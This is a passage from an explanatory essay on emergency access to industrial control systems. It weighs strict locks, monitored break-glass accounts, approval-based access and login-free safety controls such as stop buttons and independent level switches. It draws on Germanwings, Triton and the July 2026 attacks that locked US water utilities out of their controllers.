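These cases are the main objection to strict locks. A strict lock gives control to whoever is inside, so it protects people only if that person means well and can act. The Germanwings co-pilot did not mean well, while the Lufthansa first officer was unable to act. Similarly, an operator in a plant may collapse at a console that then locks itself, so that a colleague beside it can't stop a pump. An angry administrator may also change everybody else's passwords.

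Supporters of strict locks reply that an override only shifts trust to whoever can use it. A fingerprint reader that overruled the person inside would probably have saved Germanwings flight 9525. But BEA also describes a JetBlue flight in 2012 on which the captain became incoherent and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. When the original captain ran back to the door and tried to enter his code, passengers held him down while the other two pilots landed the aircraft. The same reader would have admitted him, because he was a qualified pilot assigned to that flight.

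The other options have the same problem. BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." If staff on the ground could open the door, passengers would depend on those staff and on the security of their computers. If cabin crew had an overriding code, a hijacker could threaten them until they used it.

Having two people in the cockpit makes it less likely that everything depends on one person, but the second person may not be able to prevent a deliberate crash. In 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew the aircraft into the ground while the co-pilot, who was in the cockpit, was unable to stop him. Critics of always-active emergency accounts in plants similarly argue that an account that lets in a trusted colleague when the operator collapses will also let in anyone else who learns its password.

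## The case for a monitored emergency route

Anyone can set off a fire alarm by breaking a pane of glass, but few people do it without a reason, because the alarm is loud and somebody will come to ask why. Break-glass access takes its name from these alarms, according to the Amazon Web Services guidance page *Break glass access*.

Supporters of a monitored emergency route would keep the locks and give operators a second way in, with an alarm on it. They accept that locks will sometimes keep out someone who needs access in an emergency, but they think an open console is too easy to misuse unseen. An honest operator in an emergency has no reason to mind the alarm, but it would deter most intruders. It would not deter intruders who need only a few minutes or people who don't care what happens to them afterwards, such as the Germanwings co-pilot.

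### A request with three possible answers

Access control systems normally either grant or deny a request. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that designers consider the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it. In Povey's example, an office worker with a deadline comes in early and finds that the printer's settings have changed. The worker could fix them, but only the system administrator has permission, and the administrator isn't there.

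Povey sorts actions into three types: legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which they forbid; and questionable ones, which may be honest but need more privileges than the user normally has. A pessimistic system refuses everything that the rules don't expressly allow, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Optimistic access control also grants questionable requests, records them, and leaves an administrator to undo any that turn out to be wrong.

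A monitored emergency route works only if most users behave well, questionable requests are rare and the administrator can repair the damage. Povey therefore allows an action to run this way only if a second action can reverse it and the log holds enough detail to do so. Povey's Unix prototype could restore files that a user had changed.

Actions are harder to reverse in a plant, where closing a valve doesn't bring back the chemical that has already run through it. Applied strictly, Povey's rule would let an emergency user stop a fill pump, which somebody can restart ten minutes later, but not raise the chlorine dose in a town's water. ISA sets a similar limit in its exception to dual approval, which lets one person act alone in an emergency shutdown.

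Hospitals have the same problem as Povey's office worker, with more at stake. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes a design for Hospital S. João in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used the electronic records every day. A doctor who asks for a record outside their permissions sees a warning that they can still open it, but that the system will record what they do. The doctor must then either turn back or choose a reason for continuing. If they continue, the system notifies whoever is responsible for the department concerned.

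Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, then built the idea into role-based access control, the common scheme in which permissions depend on a person's role. Their model adds the answer "break the glass" to the usual "grant" and "deny". The rule works like this:

1. If the person's role permits the action, allow it.
2. If it doesn't, but the role permits breaking the glass for that action, show a warning. If the person confirms, allow the action and carry out any duties attached to it, such as sending an alert.
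3. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose an operator from another site is covering a night shift at a water plant, with a role that allows viewing the tanks but not commanding the pumps. A tank starts to overfill. Three people might ask the system to stop the fill pump:

| Who asks | What the role permits | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular operator | Stopping the pump | Grant |
| Covering operator | Viewing, and breaking the glass to stop the pump | Break the glass |
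| Painting contractor | Nothing | Deny |

The covering operator confirms the emergency, and the pump stops. The system records the name, time and reason, messages a supervisor, and withdraws the permission after 30 minutes. If the system could only allow or refuse access, the plant would have had to choose beforehand between letting every visiting operator control its pumps all year and risking a flood.

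David Chadwick, one of the model's designers, asked the committee behind XACML, a standard language for access rules, to adopt the extra answer. In *Break the Glass policies*, a reply on the committee's mailing list, Dilli asked whether a plain yes with a duty attached would serve the same purpose. Chadwick wanted a separate answer so that any program could support emergency access without tracking whether somebody had broken the glass. The answer also gives people a chance to reconsider, and nearly half the doctors in the Porto trials stopped at that point.

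The model covers only what people may do once the system knows who they are. An operator whose account has locked after five wrong passwords can't make any request, so a plant also needs an emergency way to log in.

### One route, step by step

The tank in the earlier example overflows 12 minutes after its level sensor fails. Suppose the plant has one operator on the night shift, whose account has just locked. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the problem and 1 minute to stop the pump, which leaves 9 minutes to regain access.

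Microsoft recommends that organisations keep at least two emergency accounts that don't belong to any particular employee. It also accepts a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes it easier to tell who did what. Shared accounts suit this plant better because whoever is on shift must be able to use them, and the roster shows who was on shift.

Microsoft suggests keeping emergency credentials in fireproof safes in separate, secure places. That suits an office that can take an hour to recover its accounts, but reaching a safe across the site could take most of the operator's 9 minutes. This plant keeps a hardware key, which plugs into the console, in a sealed cabinet in the control room with a card that gives its PIN. A spare set is in a safe elsewhere. Anyone who opens the cabinet can log in, so security depends on the control room door and the alarm. CISA notes that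 plants commonly count physical access as a second authentication factor.

The emergency account is stored on the console, so it works without the identity server. It also uses a different login method from the everyday accounts, as Microsoft advises, so one fault is less likely to disable both.

To trigger the emergency route, the operator breaks the seal, plugs in the key and picks a reason from a short list. The plant exempts this account from its failed-login limit so that the limit can't cause another lockout. Microsoft similarly exempts emergency accounts from policies that could block a login, such as a demand for an approved device. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* would also exempt at least one account from multifactor authentication, whereas the company's main guidance keeps that requirement and recommends a hardware key or a certificate.

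*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for health records, limits emergency users to the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. The equivalent in a control system is an emergency account that can see everything, stop pumps and close inlet valves, but can't load programs or manage other accounts. Engineers repairing a broken system need more access. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes an emergency role for a service that runs customers' software on clusters of servers. The role has full control because the fault could be anywhere. A plant could therefore have separate emergency accounts for operators and engineers. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* also recommends a specific process for each type of emergency, because people are tempted to use a general one for everything.

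The health-records design also checks for evidence of an emergency before it releases anything. A plant could copy this by enabling the key only while a high-level alarm is active. But in this example the level sensor has failed, so the alarm might never sound, as happened at Buncefield.

Opening the cabinet sounds a buzzer in the control room and calls the on-call engineer, and logging in sends a second alert. The engineer phones the operator and can cut off the session if the answer makes no sense. Speed matters more here than in a hospital records system. *From Legislation to Practice*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes a later version of the Porto system that emailed superiors a weekly summary, which would come too late to stop somebody draining a tank. Ferreira and colleagues also worried that managers who received too many notifications would stop reading them, so use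 of the key has to stay rare.

The emergency session ends after an hour unless the operator renews it, but the account never expires. CISA suggests break-glass accounts "with limited lifespans", whereas Microsoft says emergency credentials must not expire or be removed by an automatic clean-up of unused accounts. A short session on a permanent account addresses most of both concerns, because it limits how long someone can misuse an unattended login and the key still works after three years in the cabinet.

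Whoever opened the cabinet has seen the PIN, so the next morning an administrator sets a new one, prints a new card and fits a new numbered seal. The plant does the same when somebody who knew the PIN leaves.

Microsoft has reviewers classify each use of emergency access as a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then compare the logged actions with that purpose. Reviewers at a plant should also ask why the ordinary login failed. If operators use the emergency route three times a month, their everyday permissions are probably wrong.

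**The drill.** Microsoft recommends a test at least every 90 days. AWS adds that a test should include an attempt that ought to fail, such as a login without the second factor, because a route that admits everybody would pass an ordinary test. A plant should also time the drill on a night shift with one person present. A successful one might go like this:

| Minutes after the fault | What happens |
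|---|---|
| 2 | The operator notices the rising level |
| 3 | The operator's account locks after five wrong passwords |
| 4 | The operator opens the cabinet and the alarm sounds |
| 6 | The operator is logged in with the emergency key |
| 7 | The pump stops, with 5 minutes to spare |

### What the route must not depend on

If the plant had put its emergency account on the central identity server, the account would have failed along with all the others. An engineer might also need to log in to repair the server, and the server would have to approve that login. AWS calls this a circular dependency. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, ran into circular dependencies in 2025.

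Lockouts can also happen without an attack. The AWS post on EKS lists as causes an identity provider outage, an expired certificate, a role whose identifier changes when a company reorganises its accounts, and a setting that somebody deletes or gets wrong. It recommends that engineers set up, in advance, an emergency path that shares no dependencies with the ordinary one. Creating an account during an incident adds another step that could fail.

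An emergency route can easily end up only partly independent of the normal one. AWS documents one emergency arrangement that lets staff in when Amazon's own sign-in service fails, but it still needs the customer's identity provider, so it would not help if that provider failed.

The network is another common gap. According to AWS, customers most often forget that a valid login is useless without a connection to the system. In the water plant, the operator could log in at the console and still be unable to stop the pump if a network switch between the console and the controller had lost power. The emergency key would not help, and somebody would have to go to the pump.

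CISA recommends designing each section of a plant's network so that critical functions keep running without outside networks. It also recommends credential vaults, which store passwords and change them regularly. A vault can undermine the emergency route if staff can reach the vault only through the office network, so a plant that uses one should keep a physical copy of the emergency credential on site.

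Emergency access can also come to depend on the alarm and the log. If the console refuses emergency logins whenever it can't record them, a full disk could lock the operator out. Requirement CR 2.10 of ISA's Part 4-2 addresses this by requiring products to protect essential functions when event recording fails. The operator should still get in, and the control room buzzer would still alert people nearby that somebody had opened the cabinet.

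AWS reports that a payment technology company tested its emergency route in more than 50 accounts before reorganising them, and that the reorganisation caused no lockouts. This is evidence that the route can pass tests across a large organisation, but not of how well it works in a real emergency, because nobody lost access.

### What the rules ask for

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has for years required organisations covered by its security rule to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic patient records in an emergency, but it lets them design the procedure. Microsoft publishes guidance on how its emergency accounts fit the requirement.

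For control systems, ISA's Part 4-2 lists a supervisor override as an enhancement to CR 2.1, its requirement on permissions. At the top two of the four security levels, a product must let a supervisor manually override the normal permissions "for a configurable time or sequence of events". ISA explains that an operator can then react quickly without closing the session and logging in again to an account with more privileges. In the water plant, a supervisor could give the covering operator command of the pumps for 20 minutes, and the tank levels would stay on the screen throughout.

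The override needs a supervisor, however, which makes it less useful on a night shift with one operator. Some products also lack the function. *IEC 62443 FR*, the compliance table for WinCC OA, a software package used to build operator consoles, marks both supervisor override and dual approval as "Fail". The table has a separate verdict for requirements that a plant can meet elsewhere in its system, but doesn't use it for either of these. This is only one product, but it shows that buyers can't assume the function is there. A plant that wants it should ask to see it work before buying.

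The US guidance on zero trust for operational technology, which CISA published in April 2026 with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, uses stronger wording, including the heading "Emergency Access is Non-negotiable". It says that overly restrictive access controls must not put safety, performance or reliability at risk, and it calls for documented procedures prepared in advance. It says plants could "potentially" use break-glass accounts, along with strict auditing, to achieve this, which leaves them free to provide emergency access in another way.

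The zero trust guidance also accepts that operators at some plants may share privileged accounts for everyday work, with well-monitored break-glass accounts for emergencies. This is a significant concession, because zero trust normally requires each person to prove who they are. The guidance isn't binding, though, so it doesn't guarantee emergency access for an operator locked out by a badly designed login.

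### The case against standing emergency accounts

Microsoft recommends keeping the administrator role on an emergency account permanently active. This is standing access, so an attacker who steals the credential can use it without anyone's approval. The same is true of the key in the control room cabinet, although its permissions are narrower and a thief would have to enter the room.

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) call the usual justification for break-glass accounts "fundamentally flawed" and argue that these accounts often contribute to the incidents they are supposed to resolve. Their white paper, *The Data Enclave Advantage*, from the company AlienGiraffe AI, promotes a system for granting temporary access to data. They would keep the accounts but remove their permissions, so that they could only request access. Several authorised people would have to approve each request. The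 system would then grant the permissions for a very short period, withdraw them automatically and alert the security team.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its claim. Its example of an emergency account that caused a breach is an attack on Microsoft, in which it says the intruder used "exactly this type of elevated access". But the paper earlier describes the account as an old test account that had accumulated privileges over time. Its other cases include stolen customer passwords at the data company Snowflake and a Toyota database left open to the public for almost ten years. These cases are good reasons to remove forgotten permissions, but none involves an account that its owner had sealed, monitored and tested for emergencies.

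The argument holds even without those cases. An emergency account would appeal to an attacker because it has wide powers, few people use it, and its owner has deliberately exempted it from some of the usual checks. A company that rarely tests its alarm might not find out until much later that somebody had used the account.

Bistolfi and colleagues don't say how long approval would take, and in a plant that could decide the outcome. The operator of the overfilling tank has 9 minutes to get in. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to submit a request and log in once it has been granted, which leaves 7 for the approvals. If each on-call approver has an 80% chance of answering within 7 minutes, and they answer independently, the chance of getting access in time is:

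| Approvals needed | Approvers on call | Chance of access in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 96% |
| 1 | 3 | 99% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern holds more generally. A flood becomes more likely with each extra approval a plant requires and less likely with each extra person on call. If the plant required two approvals and had two people on call, the tank would overflow in about a third of emergencies.

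The real odds could be much worse, because a single cause can make several approvers unreachable at once. A storm that floods the plant may also bring down the phone network, and at 3 a.m. everybody may be asleep. AWS recommends approval arrangements that work day and night, with substitutes for approvers who don't answer and escalation up the management chain until somebody approves. But if the system waits 5 minutes at each step, the second person has only 2 of the 7 minutes left to answer, and the third is asked too late.

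Sometimes nobody is available to approve access. Microsoft warns of a lockout in which every top administrator has to request their role, each request needs approval, and all the chosen approvers have left the directory. AWS gives the loss of an organisation's entire cloud or identity team in a disaster as one reason to have break-glass access.

Approval is also a limited check, because an approver at home can't see the tank and has to rely on what the requester says, which might be a lie. The approver is a second person who knows about the request and could stop it, but an alarm that reaches an engineer provides that too. The main difference is that when nobody answers, a system that requires approval keeps the operator locked out, while one that raises an alarm lets the operator in.

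A plant could grant an emergency access request automatically after 3 minutes unless somebody refuses it. The operator would take 2 minutes to notice the problem, 2 to request access and log in, 3 to wait and 1 to stop the pump, a total of 8 of the 12 minutes available. An intruder could also get in if nobody refused the request within 3 minutes, so this method protects a grid control centre with staff on duty all night much better than a small utility whose only engineer is asleep.

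CISA recommends on-demand access only where it doesn't compromise safety. Plants should also keep checking that it is quick enough, partly because staff may otherwise set up unofficial ways in. CISA says plants often use it for equipment suppliers' remote connections during planned maintenance. Those can usually wait an hour for approval. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* similarly divides access to cloud systems into temporary grants for most incidents and break-glass access for when the identity provider is down.

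For the water plant, this would mean on-demand grants for changing a controller's program and a sealed key for stopping a pump. The operator can use the key in 7 minutes, which is soon enough for the tank that overflows in 12. If the tank overflowed in two and a half minutes, the water would spill before the operator reached the cabinet.

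## The case for emergency controls that need no login

The water plant needed a sealed key, a spare account and an on-call engineer so that a locked-out operator could stop one pump. A safety engineer would probably ask why stopping a pump requires a login. A red button that cuts the pump's power works for anyone who can reach it and takes about a second to use.

Supporters of controls that need no login want to take emergency actions out of the software. A plant could then lock its consoles as strictly as it liked, because a lockout would interrupt production but not endanger lives. They accept that operators can't do their whole job without logging in. Their claim covers only the few actions that prevent harm, mostly stopping something or releasing pressure.

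### The stop button

In the simplest design, a current flows through the button and holds the pump's power switch closed. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, a spring opens the switch, and the motor stops. The circuit doesn't depend on software, so the button works even if the controller has crashed or an intruder has taken it over. A cut wire also breaks the circuit, so it stops the pump instead of leaving a button that doesn't work.

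ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action start the stop. That rules out a login, since typing a password takes many actions. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, but it must not interfere with protections such as fire suppression. Designers must also make it safe enough that people can press it without first working out what will happen.

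Once somebody presses the button, no start command can take effect until a person resets the button by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. This helps against intruders as well as accidents, because even someone with full control of the console could not start the pump until a person released the button.

The ISO standard doesn't require emergency stops to be wired, and it has rules for portable and wireless control stations. A stop button that reaches the motor only through a programmable controller depends on that controller's program. Plant operators who want their emergency stops to keep working during an attack therefore have to ask the supplier how the signal gets from the button to the motor.

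The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, imposes similar requirements. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. If a machine has several control positions, using one normally disables the others, but their stop controls must keep working. Losing power or the network connection must not interfere with stopping the machine.

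The regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Connecting a remote device must not create a hazard either, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. These duties apply only to new products, so they do not improve a pumping station built in 2010, and dealers can go on selling machines that reached the market under the old rules.

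Someone also has to know when to press a stop button. An operator locked out of the console may not know that a tank is filling, so a plant that relies on stop buttons needs a gauge or bell that works without the console. Both ISO and the European Union treat emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

### A safety system that waits for nobody

With a separate safety system, nobody has to notice the fault. The tank that gains 2 cubic metres a minute, for example, would overflow after 12 minutes. A level switch independent of the ordinary controls could start closing the inlet valve when 4 cubic metres of room remain, 10 minutes after the fault. If the valve takes a minute to close, at most 2 more cubic metres get in, and the tank does not overflow.

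The version of the tank that overflows in two and a half minutes gains 9.6 cubic metres a minute, so the same valve could let in 9.6 cubic metres while closing, enough to overflow it. The engineer has to put the switch lower or buy a faster valve.

Nobody has to log in to a safety system during an emergency, so the plant can restrict access to it without risking a lockout. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends such restrictions, including locked cabinets, an isolated network, and one-way data gateways for other applications that need the safety system's readings.

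The separation matters because intruders do attack shutdown rules. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies, describes intruders whose changes to controllers disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning operators. At one site the intruders kept the logic that ran the equipment and added instructions that overrode its safe limits. A shutdown rule in the same controller would not protect against that, but a level switch wired directly to the valve would still work.

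Separation can fail too. In 2017, intruders moved from the office network of a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant to its control network, then installed malware known as Triton on its safety controllers. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, which summarises the charges against one of the alleged attackers, the malware was meant to make the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice.

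Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the owners had connected the safety system to the operations network and that its key was in the position that allows programming. Both conditions made the attack easier. Supporters of separate safety systems can fairly say that this one wasn't separate and that it still failed safe. But the FBI traces the shutdown to bugs in the malware. Better-written malware might have left the plant running unprotected without anyone knowing.

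### What the safety standards say about security

Engineers who build safety systems work from IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly). Its 2010 edition took into account that security can affect safety. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (TR 63069, 2019) explains how to apply IEC 61508 together with the IEC 62443 security series. It places the safety and security risk assessments inside a higher-level one and calls for a trade-off analysis, which a plant would use to decide whether a given control should require a password. One subsection covers combining password protections.

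TR 63069 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and no plant can fail an audit against it alone. IEC (2019) lists 2026 as its stability date, when the committee decides whether to reconfirm, withdraw or revise it. The European version, CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), was confirmed after a review in February 2026. In January 2025, IEC withdrew a companion document, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), which covered coordinating safety and security work over a system's life. A separate specification for machines is still in force. VDE's *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related control systems* (2025), the German edition of a 2023 IEC document, covers security threats that could leave a machine's safety controls unable to keep it safe.

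### Hand switches and physical limits

Many pumps have a switch on the motor's panel with positions marked hand, off and auto. In auto the pump follows the controller. In hand it runs regardless of what the controller commands, and in off it stays still. An operator locked out of the console can walk to the pump and turn the switch.

A manual pump switch bypasses the software only if it is wired to control the pump directly. Some designs instead send the switch's position to the controller, and an intruder who has rewritten the controller's program could make it ignore the switch. With a true bypass, the pump may also run without the controller's protections, so someone has to stay and watch the tank.

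Physical limits work without a program or a person. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes it, and no one can change the spring by logging in. An overflow pipe near the top of a tank carries surplus water to a drain. If a chlorine pump at full speed can deliver only twice the usual dose, that is the most an intruder can add through it. The limit also binds the operator, who may need three times the usual dose on a day when the incoming water is unusually dirty.

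This is how the four mechanisms would protect the tank if its operator were locked out:

| Mechanism | 12-minute tank | 2.5-minute tank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button beside the console | Pump stops after 2 minutes | Pump stops with half a minute to spare | Somebody must notice and be in the room |
| Hand switch, 6 minutes' walk away | Pump stops after about 9 minutes | Too late | The walk |
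| Independent level switch | Inlet closes after 11 minutes | Works if the switch is low enough or the valve fast enough | The switch can fail, as at Buncefield |
| Overflow pipe | Surplus goes to a drain | Works if the pipe is wide enough | Wastes water, and would be unacceptable for petrol |

In the United States, cyber-informed engineering applies this thinking from the start of a design. The Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022, building on work at Idaho National Laboratory. Before anyone chooses a firewall, engineers identify the worst consequences that sabotage of the digital controls could have and try to make them physically impossible, or at least less harmful. The undersized chlorine pump is an example. The strategy doesn't bind utilities, and it helps most with plants not yet built, since replacing a pump costs far more than specifying a smaller one.

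### The key on the controller

The mode switch on a controller is a lock, but this group likes it because nobody can turn a physical switch from another country. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert published with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, gives utilities the same advice as Stouffer and colleagues, to keep these switches in the run position. The July intruders locked operators out by changing addresses and passwords, the kind of settings the switch protects.

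Operators lose very little when a controller's key switch is left in the run position. They can stop a pump without reprogramming the controller, which normally still accepts commands from the console in that position. For the same reason, the switch doesn't protect against an intruder who is already at the console.

The physical switch is also better than its software equivalent. The FBI and its partners say the physical switch prevents remote modification, whereas programming protection set in software can "limit who" may modify a controller remotely. The software protection therefore relies on credentials, which can be stolen.

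Somebody has to check the controller's program before turning the switch to the run position, because that locks in whatever program the controller then holds. A utility that skips the check may protect an intruder's version.

People also forget to turn the switch back, or choose not to. An engineer who looks after pumping stations an hour's drive apart has a good reason to leave all their controllers open to remote programming. For safety controllers, the FBI recommends regular audits of the physical keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a switch is in the programming position. The same alarm would make sense on ordinary controllers, especially at sites that nobody visits for weeks.

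The FBI and EPA also tell utilities to practise running their equipment by hand, and they list the ability to do so among the factors that determined how badly each July victim suffered. Staff can lose the skill if software always does the work. The advice also matters to designers, because staff can't practise closing a valve that has no handwheel or reading a level at a tank that has no gauge. A designer who treats manual control as a requirement would ask how a person with no login would perform each essential function, and how long it would take.

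### Sites with nobody there

If the nearest employee is an hour from a pumping station, nobody can press its emergency button for an hour. The delay grows when an attacker hits many sites at once. The FBI warns that when a contractor sets up similar networks for several customers, an intruder who breaks into one may be able to break into the others. If a utility has 12 unstaffed sites and two people on call, and each site takes 40 minutes including the drive, each person has six sites to visit and finishes the last one after 4 hours.

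Supporters would reply that these sites should rely on equipment that works without anyone having to visit. A float valve, like the one in a toilet cistern, shuts the inlet when the tank is full. This handles overflows well, but a tank can also run dry if an intruder turns the pump off. The FBI and EPA point out that a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The plant could wire a low-level switch to start a standby pump, but it would then need a way to stop that pump and probably a way to choose between the two pumps.

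After a few such additions, the simple backup becomes a second control system with its own faults and maintenance. There doesn't seem to be a clear point at which to stop adding. The best rule is probably to protect against the one or two worst outcomes at each site and accept the risk of the others.

### Plants too fast or complicated to run by hand

Operators can often stop a plant by hand even if they can't run it that way. If a chemical works has 200 control loops and one person can manage five, running it by hand would take 40 people on every shift. Making it safe might only require operating a handful of valves.

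An operator may also be too slow to stop a process by hand, as in the plant that Akintoye and Harrow modelled. The safety engineer's answer there is an automatic shutdown. The case for emergency controls that need no login is strongest in this situation, because no arrangement of accounts and passwords would have made the operator fast enough.

### When stopping is the danger

Stopping a system can itself do harm, so the objection to one-person shutdowns applies to stop buttons too. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and the European Union has a similar exception. Pressing a stop button on a town's main water pumps may cause the loss of pressure that the FBI and EPA warn about, so people there can't assume it is safe to press first and think later.

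For systems that must keep running, supporters look for a simple way to do so without a login. Hospitals keep a hand-squeezed bag near patients on ventilators, so a nurse can disconnect a failed machine and pump air by hand. This works well for one patient, but if an attack stopped ten ventilators on a ward, ten people would have to pump at once.

On a power grid, protective relays open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault, without waiting for an operator. But each line that opens shifts its load onto others, so opening too many can black out a region. The grid's equivalent of the hand-squeezed bag is islanding, in which a section disconnects and runs on its own generators, though this only helps places with enough local generation. The FBI and EPA advise organisations to test islanding routinely.

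Aircraft are the hardest case for emergency controls that need no login. A pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand without a password, and so could the co-pilot who deliberately crashed Germanwings flight 9525. A plant can safely let everyone in the building use a stop button because the button does only one thing. But an aircraft's emergency control gives full command of the aircraft, so access is restricted at the cockpit door instead, and the same dispute over locks applies there.

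### Emergencies that an intruder invents

Attackers can also misuse an emergency function that anyone can trigger. Mosenia (2017), in *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, studied attacks that set off a system's emergency response when nothing is wrong, whereas most earlier attacks on safety mechanisms tried to disable them. One example is a fire system that opens every door in a building, so an intruder who fakes a fire can walk into restricted rooms.

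Mosenia examined 70 sensors from ten manufacturers, mostly by reading their documentation, and attacked eight of them in realistic conditions. The attacks covered home systems and industrial level sensors, which might be used to monitor a tank. All 70 sensors had at least one communication weakness, such as unencrypted messages or a default password. Several used an identification code of only 4 to 8 bits, which allows at most 256 possibilities. An attacker making ten guesses a second could try them all within 26 seconds.

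These were wireless sensors, and the results say little about a switch on a wire. To trip a wired switch, or press a button, an attacker has to come to the site, and can then do it at only one site at a time. Plants can also require several sensors to agree:

| Who must report a high level | An intruder fakes one sensor | An intruder silences one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | Plant stops for nothing | Real overflow goes unnoticed |
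| Either of two | Plant stops for nothing | Plant still stops in an emergency |
| Both of two | Plant keeps running | Real overflow goes unnoticed |
| Any two of three | Plant keeps running | Plant still stops in an emergency |

Two out of three is the only arrangement here that withstands both attacks, and it does so only if the intruder can reach just one sensor. That is doubtful if all three are the same wireless model with the same default password. Mosenia criticises systems that rely on a single type of sensor. A float switch beside an ultrasonic gauge would be harder to fool than two identical gauges.

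The harm a false trip causes depends on what it stops. At a bottling plant, it wastes an evening's production. It can do more damage later if owners tired of false alarms switch the protection off, which Mosenia suggests some attackers would aim for. At a waterworks or a hospital, the stop itself may be all the attacker wants. Those places have reason to make their automatic stops harder to trigger than a factory would, even though a real emergency may then take longer to confirm.

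## Whether attackers or the owners' own safeguards lock operators out

The four camps expect different causes of lockouts. People who would never lock an operator out worry most about the plant's own rules, while people who want strict locks worry about an intruder shutting the owners out. There are public accounts of both, and the most widespread intruder case among them is the July 2026 attacks on US water utilities. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall another time when so many targets had suffered operational effects at once.

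### How the July intruders did it

Many water utilities have wells, tanks and pumping stations that nobody visits for days. To read tank levels remotely, a utility can connect a site's controller to a cellular modem. If the modem connects directly to the internet, strangers can reach the controller too. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement among the July victims, many of which had no firewall or gateway. CISA warned that some utilities might not know they had such a connection, because a contractor or equipment supplier could have installed the modem without recording it.

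Once connected, the intruders changed the controller's network address and set a password. A console requests the tank level from a fixed address, so it gets no reply if the controller has moved to another one. The controller may still be running the pump exactly as before, but the operator can't see it. The password then prevents an engineer who finds the controller from getting in to change the settings back.

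The same attack did little in some towns and much more in others, depending on what the controller did. An operator whose controller only reported readings lost those readings, but if the controller ran a pump, the intruders' changes could stop the pump. The FBI reported a worse problem at one organisation, which found unexplained differences in the controllers' programs at several sites. Besides regaining access, staff had to work out whether the controllers were still running by the utility's rules.

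### How many utilities, and how much harm

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, and the number of affected states later rose to at least 12. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected the public reports. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) gives the center's count for five states, a total of 51 attacks: 36 in Minnesota, 9 in Michigan, 3 in Georgia, 2 in New Jersey and 1 in Alabama. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA's figure of "over 100 internet-exposed systems" targeted in July.

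SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) presents the larger number as a count of utilities, but it is a count of systems, and one utility can own several. Operators of targeted systems did not necessarily lose control of them. Minnesota's state IT agency counted a community as affected once investigators had confirmed malicious activity on its equipment, whether or not water service suffered.

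Five places show the range:

| Place | What the operators lost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Control of the well and treatment plant | The town drew on its water tower, and the plant restarted within about two hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Contact with controllers that track levels, pressure, pumps and alarms | Crews kept the system running, and the connection was back by Tuesday afternoon |
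| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automated control | Staff kept service normal with prepared procedures, and the mayor declared a local emergency |
| New Jersey | Remote monitoring | Utilities sent staff to run the equipment by hand, with no loss of service |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pumping station failed at night and pressure dropped | The authority told customers to boil their water as a precaution |

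The New Jersey account comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the Maple Plain account comes from a statement the city issued on the day of the attack (City of Maple Plain, 2026).

Clayton County seems to have had the most serious disruption of the five. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* reports that hundreds of thousands of customers were under at least one boil-water advisory. The county's water authority described a temporary disruption in parts of the northern county in a statement quoted by The Record.

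Federal accounts of the overall harm are hard to reconcile. SecureWorld reports that CISA saw no significant disruption, but CISA's alert of 30 July mentions boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and the FBI received reports of flooding. Perhaps CISA meant that no town went without water for long. The specific reports are better evidence than the general reassurance, and they show harm, though none mentions anyone falling ill.

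### Ninety minutes in Braham

Braham has about 1,700 residents and a two-person public works department. When an operator found the pump stopped on Monday 27 July, crews took the plant offline to look for the cause. That left only the water in the tower, and the city asked residents to use less, Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*.

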